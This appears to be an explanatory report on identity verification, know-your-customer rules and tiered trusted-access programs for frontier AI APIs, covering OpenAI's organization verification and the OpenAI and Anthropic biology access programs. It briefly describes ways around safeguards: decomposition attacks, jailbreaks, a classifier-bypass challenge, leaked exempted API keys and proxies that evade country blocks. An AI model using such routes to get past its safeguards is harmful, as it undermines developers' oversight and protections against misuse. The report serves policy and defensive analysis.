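# Identity verification and tiered trusted access for frontier AI model APIs

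## What are identity verification and tiered access, and what problem do they address?

Identity verification for the most capable ("frontier") AI models means that the developer finds out who a customer is before giving them access to a model or some of its capabilities. Tiered access builds on this by sorting customers into levels, each with its own set of permitted uses. Both mostly concern the API (application programming interface), the channel through which a customer's software sends requests to a model and receives the answers. An API suits a company building a product and, equally, someone who wants to send ten thousand requests overnight from a script. A scheme that gives vetted customers help the developer blocks for everyone else is usually called a trusted access program.

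### Why the text of a request is not enough

A dual-use request serves legitimate work but could also serve an attack. For example, a security engineer might ask whether attackers could exploit a software flaw so she can decide whether to patch it immediately, and an intruder could send the same question. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives an example from biology, a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognize. Whether it is safe to answer such questions depends on who is asking and why, which can't be determined from the question alone.

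Developers' standard defense is the safeguard classifier, an automated filter that scans requests or answers and blocks or reroutes those it classifies as dangerous. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, lists what such a filter can draw on: the prompt, the model's draft answer, the rest of the conversation, the user's earlier conversations, other users' conversations, and background information about the user. Only the background information comes from outside the text, and it is the only input that requires users to give up some privacy and go to some trouble to supply it. Users can make up anything they type, including a claim to run a hospital's security team.

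So a developer who works from text alone must either refuse experts with good reasons (over-refusal) or help some people with bad reasons (under-refusal). A more accurate classifier doesn't solve this, since it can't tell two identical requests apart. Under-refusal also allows decomposition attacks, in which an attacker splits a plainly harmful question that the filter would have stopped into a series of harmless-looking ones that it lets through, then combines the answers.

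Wybitul proposes refusing grey-zone requests by default and unlocking them by category. In his example for pathogen biology, basic knowledge stays open to everyone, protocols for CRISPR gene editing require an ID check, and questions about viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. He distinguishes two uses of such a scheme, and the distinction matters for every program developers have built since. Verification only adds an option for honest users when the model already refuses a request, but it burdens people who were doing no harm when the model now answers freely.

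He estimates from usage data published by the developer Anthropic that this burden would affect at most 0.85% of queries, even if every query that touched on pathogens required verification. For comparison, one existing classifier system wrongly refuses about 0.5% of queries. The affected queries come disproportionately from biologists, however, and could make up a very large share of the queries they send. The claim that unlocking already-refused answers "need not" hurt safety also depends on the checks being strict enough to deter nearly all adversaries, which the paper, a workshop proposal, assumes but does not test.

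### Who is this, is it still them, and what may they do?

A working program combines three separate steps.

Identity proofing ties an account to a real person, usually by comparing a government ID with a live selfie. The equivalent for a company is organization verification, which checks the person or legal entity behind the account. The developer does this once or at long intervals.

Authentication establishes that whoever is connecting is the customer who passed the identity check. People authenticate with passwords and security keys, while software mostly uses an API key, a long secret string attached to each request. The weakness of API keys is that the server treats anyone who has one as the customer. Engineers paste keys into code, pass them to colleagues and sometimes publish them by accident, and even a careful identity check does little good if a stranger is using the key.

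Authorization determines what an authenticated customer may do, and this is the step where access tiers apply. Two customers whose identities are equally well verified can have very different permissions, such as one for ordinary programming help and the other for analysis of how an attacker could exploit a flaw.

None of this establishes intent, since a passport gives a name, a birth date and a nationality, and people with clean records do commit crimes. Wybitul expects ID checks to add modest benefits at under $2 per user, mainly by leaving an audit trail for investigators and deterring people who fear being found. Forged and borrowed documents weaken both benefits. For riskier material, he wants proof, such as a government certificate for handling dangerous pathogens, that an outside authority has already trusted the person with something comparable.

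Shah and colleagues would add evidence about purpose. A developer could ask applicants how they intend to use the model and review their answers, much as academic institutions review protocols for dual-use research. It could also review their past queries. After granting access, it could watch for a sudden jump in volume, a change in who owns the account, or connections from sanctioned countries. To detect those connections, it may have to forbid VPNs (services that mask a user's location). All of this evidence is circumstantial, but a stated purpose gives the developer something to compare later behavior with, so an applicant who lied has to keep acting consistently with the lie.

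### What banks collect, and why

Most of these ideas are based on know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which require banks to establish who a customer is and what risk the customer poses, both before and during service. Governments imposed these rules because money launderers and financiers of terrorism need accounts and prefer ones that can't be traced to them.

In the United States, the Bank Secrecy Act requires a bank to form a "reasonable belief" that it knows each customer's true identity. The bank takes proof such as a government ID and checks the name against lists of known or suspected terrorists. Higher-risk customers get enhanced due diligence, which can include a search for damaging press coverage and a manual review of past transactions. If the customer is a company, the bank must also identify its beneficial owners, the people who really control or profit from the business. *Oversight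 for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) also lists ongoing monitoring and reporting suspicious activity to the government as duties that continue after the account opens.

Their history of the system suggests that it can't simply be copied. From 1972 to 1985, regulators did not enforce the reporting rules, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports, but also to more evasion. Customers learned to split up sums to stay below the $10,000 a day at which banks had to report, a practice known as structuring, which Congress later made a crime. Compliance is also expensive. US institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on all financial-crime compliance in 2022.

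Egan and Heim described a federal rule, due to start in January 2024, that would require companies to report their owners to the Treasury. According to American Banker, a later final rule permanently exempts domestic companies, so banks lose one way of finding out who owns a customer. AI developers will have the same problem when they try to find out who owns a small American firm.

### Proposals for people who rent chips

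Proposals to apply KYC to AI existed by 2023. Egan and Heim note that Microsoft had called for a KYC program in its report *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, and they developed the idea for customers who rent computing power. The United States had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, but a Chinese company could still rent time on the same chips through a cloud provider. In October 2023, Egan and Heim proposed that the US government require cloud providers to identify any customer whose computing use passed a threshold, measured in total operations. They suggested starting at roughly the amount used to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, which would have covered a handful of projects.

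Above the threshold, a provider would collect a company's proof of incorporation and the names, birth dates, nationalities and ID numbers of its directors and beneficial owners, and would verify these against government registries. It would also ask what the computing power was for. Egan and Heim acknowledged that the answer would be hard to check, because some cloud services make it technically impossible for the provider to look at a customer's data, and training a model can be hard to distinguish from running one. They also expected developers to split large projects among several accounts or providers to stay below the threshold. Their scheme covered the development of models but not the use of finished ones.

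The US Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a related rule on 29 January 2024. It grew from a January 2021 executive order that addressed a different problem. According to The Record's *Know-your-customer executive order facing stiff opposition from cloud industry*, Chinese and Russian hackers were renting American servers, which gave their attacks a domestic internet address and put them on networks that the National Security Agency is not allowed to monitor. The proposal would require cloud providers to run a "Customer Identification Program", which the Department of Commerce equated with know-your-customer. Providers would verify their foreign customers and ensure that foreign resellers did the same. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, they would also report certain transactions involving large AI models that could assist malicious cyber activity.

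The proposed rule drew objections over privacy and cost. CDT's *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy*, a summary of the digital-rights group's comments, pointed out that providers cannot identify their foreign customers without also requiring identification from American ones. It also argued that the reports on AI training would compel disclosures that a federal privacy statute forbids without legal process. Companies objected to the cost and warned that honest developers would move to providers abroad, according to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*. Comments closed on 29 April 2024, and the rule seems to have stalled since. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order*, a tracker entry, still gave the status as "processing consultation" in a copy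 from April 2026, and there is no sign of a final rule or a formal withdrawal.

Export controls now also address the worry about rented chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, BIS (2026), announced an interim final rule on remote access on 15 November 2026. It took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Suppliers now need a license if they know their hardware is going to a data center abroad that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries. They have to ask about the data center's own customers, and if the data center doesn't give enough information, they are presumed to know of a violation, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). WilmerHale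 also doubts whether BIS has the statutory authority for the whole rule.

Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) reports that the new rule also covers computing power used to train or supply models for companies in the restricted group. This comes close to regulating model access, but the duties fall on those who supply or operate the hardware, and the rule does not require model developers to check API customers' passports.

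### From renting chips to using a finished model

In April 2025, Shah and colleagues discussed vetting the people who use a finished model. They thought the need had not yet arrived, because early evidence suggested that existing models did not yet add meaningfully to anyone's ability to cause severe harm. Their section on access restrictions begins with a policy on which uses justify access to a model's dual-use capabilities. They then borrow methods for vetting users from banking, where checks include government ID, terrorist lists and press searches, and from gene synthesis, where US guidance recommends that companies confirm a customer is a legitimate member of the scientific community before shipping DNA.

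Their more original contribution is about how to restrict a dangerous capability, X, to approved users. A developer could give the public a version of the model without X, either by leaving the relevant material out of the training data or by "unlearning" it afterwards, and keep the full version on a separate, secured connection. Or it could give everyone the full model and add a permission-checking layer that looks up whether a user has passed review whenever a request would use X. The second approach gives more people the better model, and honest users are checked only when they need X. Because the layer is separate from the model's training to refuse, a simple jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its restrictions) does not get past it. But the layer has to detect every attempt to use X, so this approach still relies partly on the classifier.

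A model developer is better placed than a cloud provider to check how customers use its service. A cloud provider can bill for chip-hours without knowing what ran on them. A model developer processes every prompt and answer, so unless it has contractually agreed not to keep them, it can compare what customers do with what they said they would do.

### Different aims need different checks

"Verification" covers at least four aims, and a check designed for one can be nearly useless for another. For example, an American software company with real directors and a clean history would pass an ID check and sanctions screening, but it could still use the model's answers to train a competing model. A virologist with excellent credentials at a reputable institute is still not allowed an account if the developer does not serve her country.

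Preventing catastrophic misuse is the most demanding of them. A single wrong approval could be enough to cause a catastrophe, so the developer needs evidence of competence and purpose, tight authentication and continued monitoring, which are practical only for a small group. Wybitul warns that requiring such evidence can be unfair, because the certificates that would count do not exist in every country. He suggests manual approval in the meantime.

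Enforcing bans is simpler, because the developer only has to recognize someone it has already banned. An ID check, such as the organization verification that OpenAI introduced in April 2025, is a reasonable fit for this, whatever the customer's profession. The check works only if the developer or its contractor keeps some record of the documents it has seen. That record links people's real names to what they privately asked the model.

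The passport of the employee who opened an account is weak evidence of whether export or regional limits apply to the customer. The November 2026 chip rule depends on where a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) advises suppliers that they may need to identify their customers' customers. A developer with similar limits on its API would also have to trace who owns its customers and whether they resell access.

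Distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, is hard to catch with any identity check. Each request can be harmless, so a filter for dangerous content has nothing to flag, and a rival can spread the requests over many ordinary accounts. Shah and colleagues treated distillation as a threat still to be confirmed, and thought that a model's refusals might keep its dangerous capabilities from being copied. They proposed detection, rate limits and access restrictions if the threat proved real. Identity verification can help by showing when many accounts belong to the same owner.

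## What did API customers have to prove before 2025, and what changed that April?

In 2024, opening an OpenAI API account typically required an email address, a phone number, a payment card and a location in a country that OpenAI supported. These were weak evidence of the customer's identity, because anyone can open another email account, and a working card shows only that a bank knows the cardholder, who may not be the person sending the requests. According to an undated OpenAI help page, *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*, the company occasionally requested a government ID to confirm that users were eligible for its services.

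How much a customer could use the API depended mainly on spending. OpenAI sorted organizations into five usage tiers, and those that spent more moved up and could send more requests. A customer could move up without explaining what it was building, so these tiers differed from those in a trusted access program. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company cut the five tiers to three on 6 October 2026 and still upgrades organizations automatically as their total credit purchases grow.

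### Blocking countries by their traffic

On 24 June 2024, OpenAI emailed developers that from 9 July it would take extra measures against API traffic from places not on its supported-country list. Yicai Global reported that the list had 188 countries and regions and left out mainland China, Hong Kong and Macao. The Decoder's *OpenAI to restrict API access for unsupported countries in July* reported that Russia, Iran and North Korea were missing too.

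OpenAI had never officially offered its services in mainland China or Hong Kong. Chen reported that developers there had been using proxies and servers abroad to get around the restriction. A spokeswoman told BNN Bloomberg (2024) only that the company was taking "additional steps to block API traffic", and GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China* noted that the company gave no specific reason.

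A block on traffic checks where a request comes from, not who sent it. The Decoder described a developer who received the warning email and wanted to comply, but he ran several projects, each with its own API key, and did not know how to find which key was producing the traffic from unsupported regions. A Chinese company that sent its requests through a server in a supported country would have been even harder to spot, at least if OpenAI relied on network addresses.

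OpenAI left it to its customers to check the people who used their products. In a copy from August 2026, OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises developers, under the heading "Know your customer", to make users register and log in, perhaps through an existing Gmail, LinkedIn or Facebook account. It adds that asking for a credit card or an ID card reduces the risk further. IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a 'first step,' say analysts* mentioned this advice in April 2025, so it is at least that old. The advice is much weaker than a bank's duty to know its customers, because a developer who ignores it breaks no rule.

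OpenAI has since given developers a way to show which user is behind a request without revealing the user's name. The developer attaches a "safety identifier", a scrambled version of the username or email address, and OpenAI can then block that user without blocking the developer's other customers. This is also optional.

### One person's ID for a whole organization

In April 2025, OpenAI introduced a status called Verified Organization. Singh (2025), citing the company's support page, reported that this status would give access to certain upcoming models. The first of these, o3 and o4-mini, came out on 16 April.

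*OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a hostile post by a developer on OpenAI's forum, and *OpenAI API Organization Authentication*, a neutral customer guide by ax Inc., both describe the procedure. The applicant opened the organization's general settings and clicked "Verify Organization". OpenAI required a payment method on file, even from customers who still had prepaid credit. The next button led to the website of Persona, a company that checks identities for other businesses. There the applicant accepted both companies' privacy policies, ticked a box consenting to the processing of biometric information, and chose a country of residence and a type of document.

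The applicant then had to photograph the document, since Persona did not accept uploaded files. Anyone who had started on a desktop computer got a QR code to continue on a phone. Next, the applicant took a selfie. According to Persona's description of its selfie checks, which a forum user copied into the thread, the company typically compares the details on the ID with official databases and any other information the user has supplied. It then tests the selfie or video for "liveness", meaning signs that a real person is in front of the camera, and compares the face with the portrait on the ID.

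When verification succeeded, the settings page showed "Organization Verified". OpenAI told developers in its forum post *New GPT Image Model in the API* that verification should take only a couple of minutes, and a later reply put the wait between verification and access at about 45 minutes. Some applicants could not complete verification because their links expired or their photos were too blurry.

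The check was narrower than the name "verified organization" suggests. In *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, Forrester expected developers to have to prove their affiliation with the organization. Neither walkthrough includes such a step or any request for company papers. A verified organization was therefore an account for which one real person had shown an acceptable ID and taken a selfie, and everyone who held one of the organization's API keys benefited from that person's verification.

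Each ID could verify only one organization every 90 days. This limit was harder to get around than one based on email addresses or payment cards, because a person can easily get more of those but usually has only a few government documents. A banned user who kept opening new accounts could verify about four organizations a year with the same ID. The rule also restricted consultants and founders who legitimately ran several organizations, but it hindered a company that could ask fifty employees for their passports much less.

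The ID also had to come from a supported country, so OpenAI now checked where a customer's ID was issued as well as where their traffic came from. It still did not check nationality. ax Inc. lists residence cards and visas among the accepted documents, so a Chinese citizen with a Japanese residence card would apparently have qualified.

### What unverified customers could not use

Both o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which work through a problem in a long internal text before they answer. OpenAI does not show customers that text, but the API can return a summary of it. The API can also "stream" an answer, sending it piece by piece as the model writes it, so that a person watching the screen doesn't have to wait for the end. The author of *OpenAI Non-Announcement* listed what OpenAI withheld from unverified customers, and it depended on their usage tier:

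| Model or feature | Unverified, tiers 1–3 | Unverified, tiers 4–5 |
|---|---|---|
| o3 and o4-mini | Blocked | Available |
| Reasoning summaries | Blocked | Blocked |
| Streaming from o3 | Blocked | Blocked |
| gpt-image-1 (images) | Blocked | Blocked |

A customer in OpenAI's top tier had to verify his organization before he could stream answers from o3, according to an error message he posted in the forum thread *Need verification for o3 streaming despite being Tier 5?*. The same request worked without streaming. Another participant quoted OpenAI's help page, which said that verified organizations could stream o3 and get reasoning summaries from o1, o3-mini, o3 and o4-mini. The page added that some organizations might already have this access without verification.

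The dividing line between tiers 3 and 4 is less certain. OpenAI's launch announcement, as iClarified reproduced it, said only that "some developers" would need to verify to use the two models. The explicit rule comes from a reply in a forum thread, *Announcement* (2025), and the person who posted the reply later marked it as outdated and incorrect.

OpenAI said in its forum post that access to the image model required verification, but in *Introducing our latest image generation model in the API* (2025), published on 23 April, it said that "some developers" might need to verify. In *Gpt-images-1 403;What are the conditions for requesting this model gpt-image-1?*, a tier 5 customer reported being refused, so high spending did not guarantee an exemption.

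### What the choice of features suggests

The restriction on reasoning summaries is the clearest sign that OpenAI was worried about distillation. A rival gains more if it can copy a model's steps as well as its answers, and because OpenAI hid the raw reasoning from everyone, verified or not, the summary was the closest substitute a customer could get. The restriction also covered summaries from two older models, o1 and o3-mini, and applied to the biggest spenders, who would probably include any well-funded rival. If OpenAI had mainly feared that criminals would ask o1 for dangerous instructions, withholding the summary while still providing the answer would have made little sense. Safety may also have played some part, because a summary could contain a hazardous detail that the model had left out of its answer.

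This explanation doesn't account for the restriction on streaming, since a rival collecting training data gets the same text whether it arrives in pieces or all at once. A safety motive is more plausible. A filter can check a complete answer before the customer sees any of it, but a customer who is streaming already has part of the answer by the time a problem appears. In its guidance on the safety checks introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI explains that it may hold back a stream to a suspicious user while it runs more checks, and that it sends nothing if the answer fails. The guidance came after the restriction on o3, so it supports this motive but doesn't prove it. OpenAI may also have wanted to give businesses a reason to verify, because a chatbot that can't stream feels slow.

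OpenAI exempted high spenders from the restriction on the models themselves, which suggests that it treated a long payment record as a partial substitute for an ID. This makes sense as a defense against people who open cheap accounts and abandon them once caught.

Later restrictions did not obviously depend on how dangerous a model was. After GPT-5 came out, users in another OpenAI forum thread again found that they could use a model but not stream its output, although their reports conflicted and one got the error even with streaming off. By March 2026, a user in *Why do some models require verification?* could use gpt-5.2-pro without verification but not the older GPT-5. Another participant told him that the two models had different risk levels, and a third said that explanation was made up. OpenAI does not appear to have explained the difference.

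### Stated reasons and guesses

OpenAI described the purpose of verification in general terms as safety. On the original support page, which IT Brew quoted, the company wrote that a small minority of developers intentionally broke its usage policies, and it was adding verification "to mitigate unsafe use of AI" while keeping advanced models available to other developers. According to an unofficial copy of its developer guide, *Reasoning models*, the checks on o3, o4-mini and reasoning summaries were for "safe deployment". For gpt-image-1, the reason was "to reduce abuse". These phrases could cover anything from deepfakes to the copying of models, but none mentions distillation.

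IT Brew asked OpenAI which threats it had in mind and got no answer. Its article pointed to research OpenAI had published that year on customers who used its models for surveillance and romance scams. It also cited a January 2025 Bloomberg report that Microsoft's security researchers had seen people they believed were linked to the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek extracting a large amount of data through OpenAI's API. The journalist, not OpenAI, linked that report to the new check. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) instead mentioned the check alongside OpenAI's removal of accounts from China and North Korea.

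Forrester's analysts gave a longer list of expected motives. They thought OpenAI wanted to shut out developers from hostile countries, enforce its rate limits better, protect its models from theft, and tie each developer to a single organization. They also thought it wanted to link a real name to any dangerous prompt that got past its filters. This last aim is the audit trail that Wybitul expects from ID checks, and it is close to OpenAI's stated purpose. It also answers a common complaint on the forum, that OpenAI already had customers' names and card numbers and that banks had already verified those customers. Unlike a bank's check, a live selfie shows that the cardholder is the person using the account, at least when the applicant takes it.

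OpenAI was probably also thinking about distillation, given the timing and the restriction on summaries. But the evidence is circumstantial, and the restrictions on streaming and the image model suggest that it had other concerns too. It could describe all of these aims as preventing abuse.

### The check in 2026

A copy of OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* dated 10 August 2026 divides the process into business verification and identity verification. A product may require either or both. OpenAI had not changed these rules by 17 November.

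Business verification covers what the 2025 procedure left out. OpenAI asks for the organization's legal name, its address, accurate information about its activities or intended use of the models and, optionally, a tax or registration number. It may also request official documents and evidence that the applicant is authorized to act for the organization. It can compare this information with business-registration or tax records and run "compliance or risk screening", then approve the application, decline it or ask for more information.

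This is much closer to what a bank does with a new company. One difference is that OpenAI does not list beneficial owners among what applicants should be ready to provide, although its risk screening might include a search for them. A properly registered firm that someone else secretly controls might therefore still pass.

Identity verification has become stricter. OpenAI requires the original physical document and rejects scans, screenshots and digital ID cards. This is a problem for people who keep their ID on their phone, as a Polish customer had already complained in 2025. The 90-day rule is also gone, and a person can now verify only one account or organization. OpenAI warns that repeated attempts may lead to blocked access. A founder with two companies presumably needs someone else to verify the second, and a banned user can no longer wait three months and reuse the same passport. One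 forum user had suspected that lifetime bans were the real purpose of the check. The new limit would make such bans easier to enforce, but OpenAI has not confirmed that this is the purpose.

OpenAI also says that nobody can manually override a result and that it will not give details about a decision. Applicants can retry or appeal only if the notice or the product offers that option. A fraudster therefore can't persuade a support agent to approve him, but an honest applicant whose ID the software misreads may have no way to get the error corrected. Applicants who fail keep the access they already had.

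OpenAI now uses verification for purposes beyond model safety, such as advertising, which requires business verification. Its help page no longer lists the models and features that depend on verification and gives no reason for the requirement. OpenAI's *Image generation*, a guide that covers models released in September 2026, still says that developers may have to verify first, to ensure that people use the models responsibly.

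People can still use stolen credentials to get around the check, as Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, pointed out to IT Brew in April 2025. OpenAI has since added optional protections. In May 2026 it let customers' software use short-lived access tokens instead of long-lived keys, and in September it let administrators set a maximum lifetime for new keys or disable key creation.

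OpenAI warns that some models and programs require a separate review, even for fully verified organizations. According to its changelog, these include GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research, and the specialized models in Daybreak, its program for cybersecurity work.

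## How do vetted researchers get access to sensitive biology help?

OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, run programs that give vetted researchers more detailed answers about viruses. The companies judge the institution behind the account, including what it researches and how it protects its systems. These programs are separate from OpenAI's organization verification, which does not give customers this access. Both companies created the programs because the biological safeguards they tightened as a precaution in mid-2025 also hindered legitimate scientists.

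### Why biology came first

Anthropic said it focused on biological risk because an attack with a dangerous pathogen could kill a great many people, and such an attack was becoming more plausible as language models' knowledge of virology and genetic engineering quickly improved.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Its policy requires them for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) states that the company did not yet know whether Opus 4 fit this description, but could not rule it out because the model had done clearly better than its predecessor on related tests. Anthropic also wanted practice with the protections before it definitely needed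 them.

OpenAI followed in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent. According to the company's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, this was the first model it treated as having "High" capability in biology under its Preparedness Framework, which bases safeguards on what a model can do.

The evidence that models help people make weapons is mixed. A randomized study of 153 participants found that access to mid-2025 models did not significantly improve novices' performance on virology-related laboratory tasks (reviewed in Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, 2026). But in a 2026 study of computer-based tasks, novices with a model were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. The laboratory study is also weak evidence about today's models, which are more than a year newer. The case for strict safeguards therefore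 depends more on how bad an attack could be than on demonstrated misuse.

Anthropic's 2025 classifiers initially covered only biological weapons. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company was trying to "really narrowly target the most pernicious" misuses. It was more concerned about sustained help than about single facts that anyone can look up, because it expected a non-expert to need dozens of answers over weeks or months.

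Even a narrow filter affects some scientists, because their work can closely resemble an attacker's. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, whose developers have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards could create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

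### Anthropic's exemptions

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard called for criteria for giving trusted users different access. In May 2025, Anthropic described a system for verifying organizations it already had a relationship with. The company checked that each organization was legitimate, had basic security measures and had followed Anthropic's usage policy. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), staff did this vetting manually and granted exemptions where a customer's legitimate business needs required them.

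Anthropic exempted approved customers from certain classifier actions. It kept monitoring their use and reserved the right to turn the classifiers back on if it saw signs of misuse or work outside the exemption's scope.

Anthropic also counted these exemptions among the ways an attacker might get sustained help, although it thought this unlikely. It paid outside firms to watch for leaked API keys, and in particular for markets selling keys from exempted organizations. The results of a public challenge suggest that such a key would be valuable because its holder could skip most of the work of getting past the classifiers. Anthropic asked people to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model guarded by an earlier version of the classifiers. Of the 339 who got past them on the first question, only four managed all eight, and those four needed about 50 hours on average.

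In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a more capable model, with almost all biology questions blocked. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model answers instead. The launch met an immediate backlash from AI researchers, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. Anthropic said it had expected to frustrate biologists, but that refining the classifier first would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

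On 7 August, Anthropic announced a new version of the classifier that reduced biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model, Opus 5, by about 85% in the company's own tests. The change mostly helped clinicians and people asking about lab results, symptoms or schoolwork. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so, according to Anthropic, Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

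API customers probably noticed less of a difference. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy that advises life-science companies on AI, reports in *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) that total fallbacks fell by roughly 67% on the Claude.ai website but only 7% on the Claude Platform, Anthropic's API service. These figures include fallbacks for cybersecurity.

### The program that followed

Biologists who need more than Opus offers can apply for, or wait to be invited to use, a model with looser safeguards. Anthropic sells the same underlying model as Fable, which has the full safeguards, and as Mythos, which only vetted organizations can use. On 27 August 2026, Anthropic said it was working with the US government on a program that would let life-science professionals use Mythos-class models. It had enrolled the first participants but did not say how many. When it released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1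 in September, Anthropic said it expected to open enrollment for scientists soon.

This appears to be the scheme that Anthropic now calls the Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic says it gives life-science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards "more permissive for biology-related work". IntuitionLabs reported that the program was an invite-only beta in early September and that Anthropic had described the vetting only at a high level. For approved users, Mythos 5.1 still runs classifiers for the same categories of harm, apparently with a different threshold.

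Anthropic also continued to offer case-by-case exemptions. It told applicants for its 2026 rare-disease research grants, open until 2 August, that projects likely to run into the biology classifiers might be eligible for one. Its general AI for Science program provides free credits, but according to a January 2026 copy of the program's help page, these include no access to non-public models and no exemption from the usage policy. Biologists who receive the credits can therefore still run into the same blocks as other users.

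### OpenAI's application routes

OpenAI's Special Access Program dates from 2025, and its help page was still online in July 2026. The program is for "select institutions" that already have a service agreement with the company. OpenAI considers a range of governance and safety indicators and names three: biosafety controls, security controls and intended use. It gives no minimum standard for any of them, so an applicant can't tell in advance whether, say, an approved biosafety committee would be enough.

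OpenAI gives approved institutions more detailed answers in dual-use areas. It still blocks anything associated with weaponization or other acute risks, applies its usual policies and watches for abuse. Institutions apply through their account representative, so a laboratory without one cannot apply.

By September 2026, OpenAI had a broader alternative, Trusted Access for Biology Research, which covers its mainline models. As of 1 September, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is a public application form with contract terms attached. OpenAI had a nearly identical form online by June, with "life sciences" in its web address. An organization can apply without an OpenAI account, and if it has no signed agreement with the company, OpenAI's standard one applies. OpenAI has not explained how the new program relates to the Special Access Program, but it looks like a replacement for most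 customers.

The applicant must have a verifiable identity, a verifiable affiliation with the organization and the authority to act for it. The research must fit the organization's mission. OpenAI lists many acceptable purposes, including vaccine development, public-health work, supervised teaching and the evaluation of life-science investments. Approval covers only the activities described in the application, so a university approved for vaccine research couldn't use the same access for an unrelated virology project. The organization must tell OpenAI if any information in its application changes.

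Much of the contract is about the customer's own staff. The organization promises to have:

- policies on misconduct and channels for reporting it;
- basic controls against insider threats, such as periodic access reviews, separation of duties and, where appropriate, background checks;
- a named person who is responsible for monitoring insider threats and overseeing use of the program.

It must also report suspected unauthorized access or misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI can ask for more documents at any time and can end access without a refund.

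OpenAI may check some of these promises, but the form mainly makes the customer responsible for them. An organization can tick the box for an insider-threat program it doesn't have, but a false answer is a material breach of contract, which gives OpenAI clear grounds to cut the customer off. The form also gives investigators a named person to contact.

### GPT-Rosalind and its sponsored partners

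OpenAI directs organizations that need its most capable biology model to GPT-Rosalind, the life-science model it introduced in April 2026. Access requires a separate review, even for organizations already approved to ask OpenAI's ordinary models more sensitive questions.

In May, OpenAI added Rosalind Biodefense, which sponsors access to GPT-Rosalind for developers who build defenses against biological threats. Their projects might model epidemics, detect outbreaks early or screen orders for synthetic DNA. Fourth Eon Biosecurity, one of the first participants, works on DNA screening based on what a sequence does, which could catch a dangerous design that doesn't match any known pathogen.

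At the same time, OpenAI extended access to selected US government and allied partners with public-health and biodefense missions. It also named three large research organizations it was working with or giving access to. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is studying how AI can help evaluate potential medical countermeasures. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to use GPT-Rosalind to screen mutant enzymes, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) is trying to speed up vaccine development.

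### What the companies check

The programs differ in how much they rely on a customer's past behavior, its internal controls and the purpose of its work.

| Program and date of description | Who can get in | What the developer considers | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's classifier exemptions, May 2025 | Organizations it already knows | Legitimacy, security, compliance history, business need | Exemption from certain classifier actions |
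| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, September 2026 | Invited life-science researchers | Described only at a high level | Claude models with looser biology safeguards |
| OpenAI's Special Access Program, July 2026 | Select institutions with service agreements | Biosafety, security, intended use | More detailed dual-use answers |
| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research, September 2026 | Organizations, including new customers | Identity, affiliation, research purpose, promises about insider risk | Mainline models for approved biology work |
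| OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense, May 2026 | Qualified research teams and companies worldwide | Defensive purpose and public benefit | Sponsored use of GPT-Rosalind |

Judging institutions has practical advantages over judging individuals. A university or drug company has a public record that a reviewer can check and managers who can discipline a researcher. It also has more to lose than an individual with a new account. One review can cover hundreds of scientists, which takes much less work than examining each person's career and intentions.

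But the developer then depends on the institution to choose and supervise the people who use the model. Chan and colleagues treat insiders as a distinct risk because they can bypass verification, authorization and monitoring. This explains why OpenAI asks for a named person to watch for insider threats. Naming someone doesn't guarantee that they do the job well, and a colleague could find it hard to suspect a trusted scientist with a plausible project.

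It is also unclear how selective the programs are, because neither company's descriptions of them include the number of applicants, approvals or refusals. Even an approval rate would be hard to interpret, since a low one could mean that reviewers were careful, or that the conditions put off good laboratories and attracted poor applications. Anthropic's offer of 10,000 free or discounted seats for scientists, announced on 27 August, is separate and does not unlock the blocked biology work.

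### Scientists without a large institution

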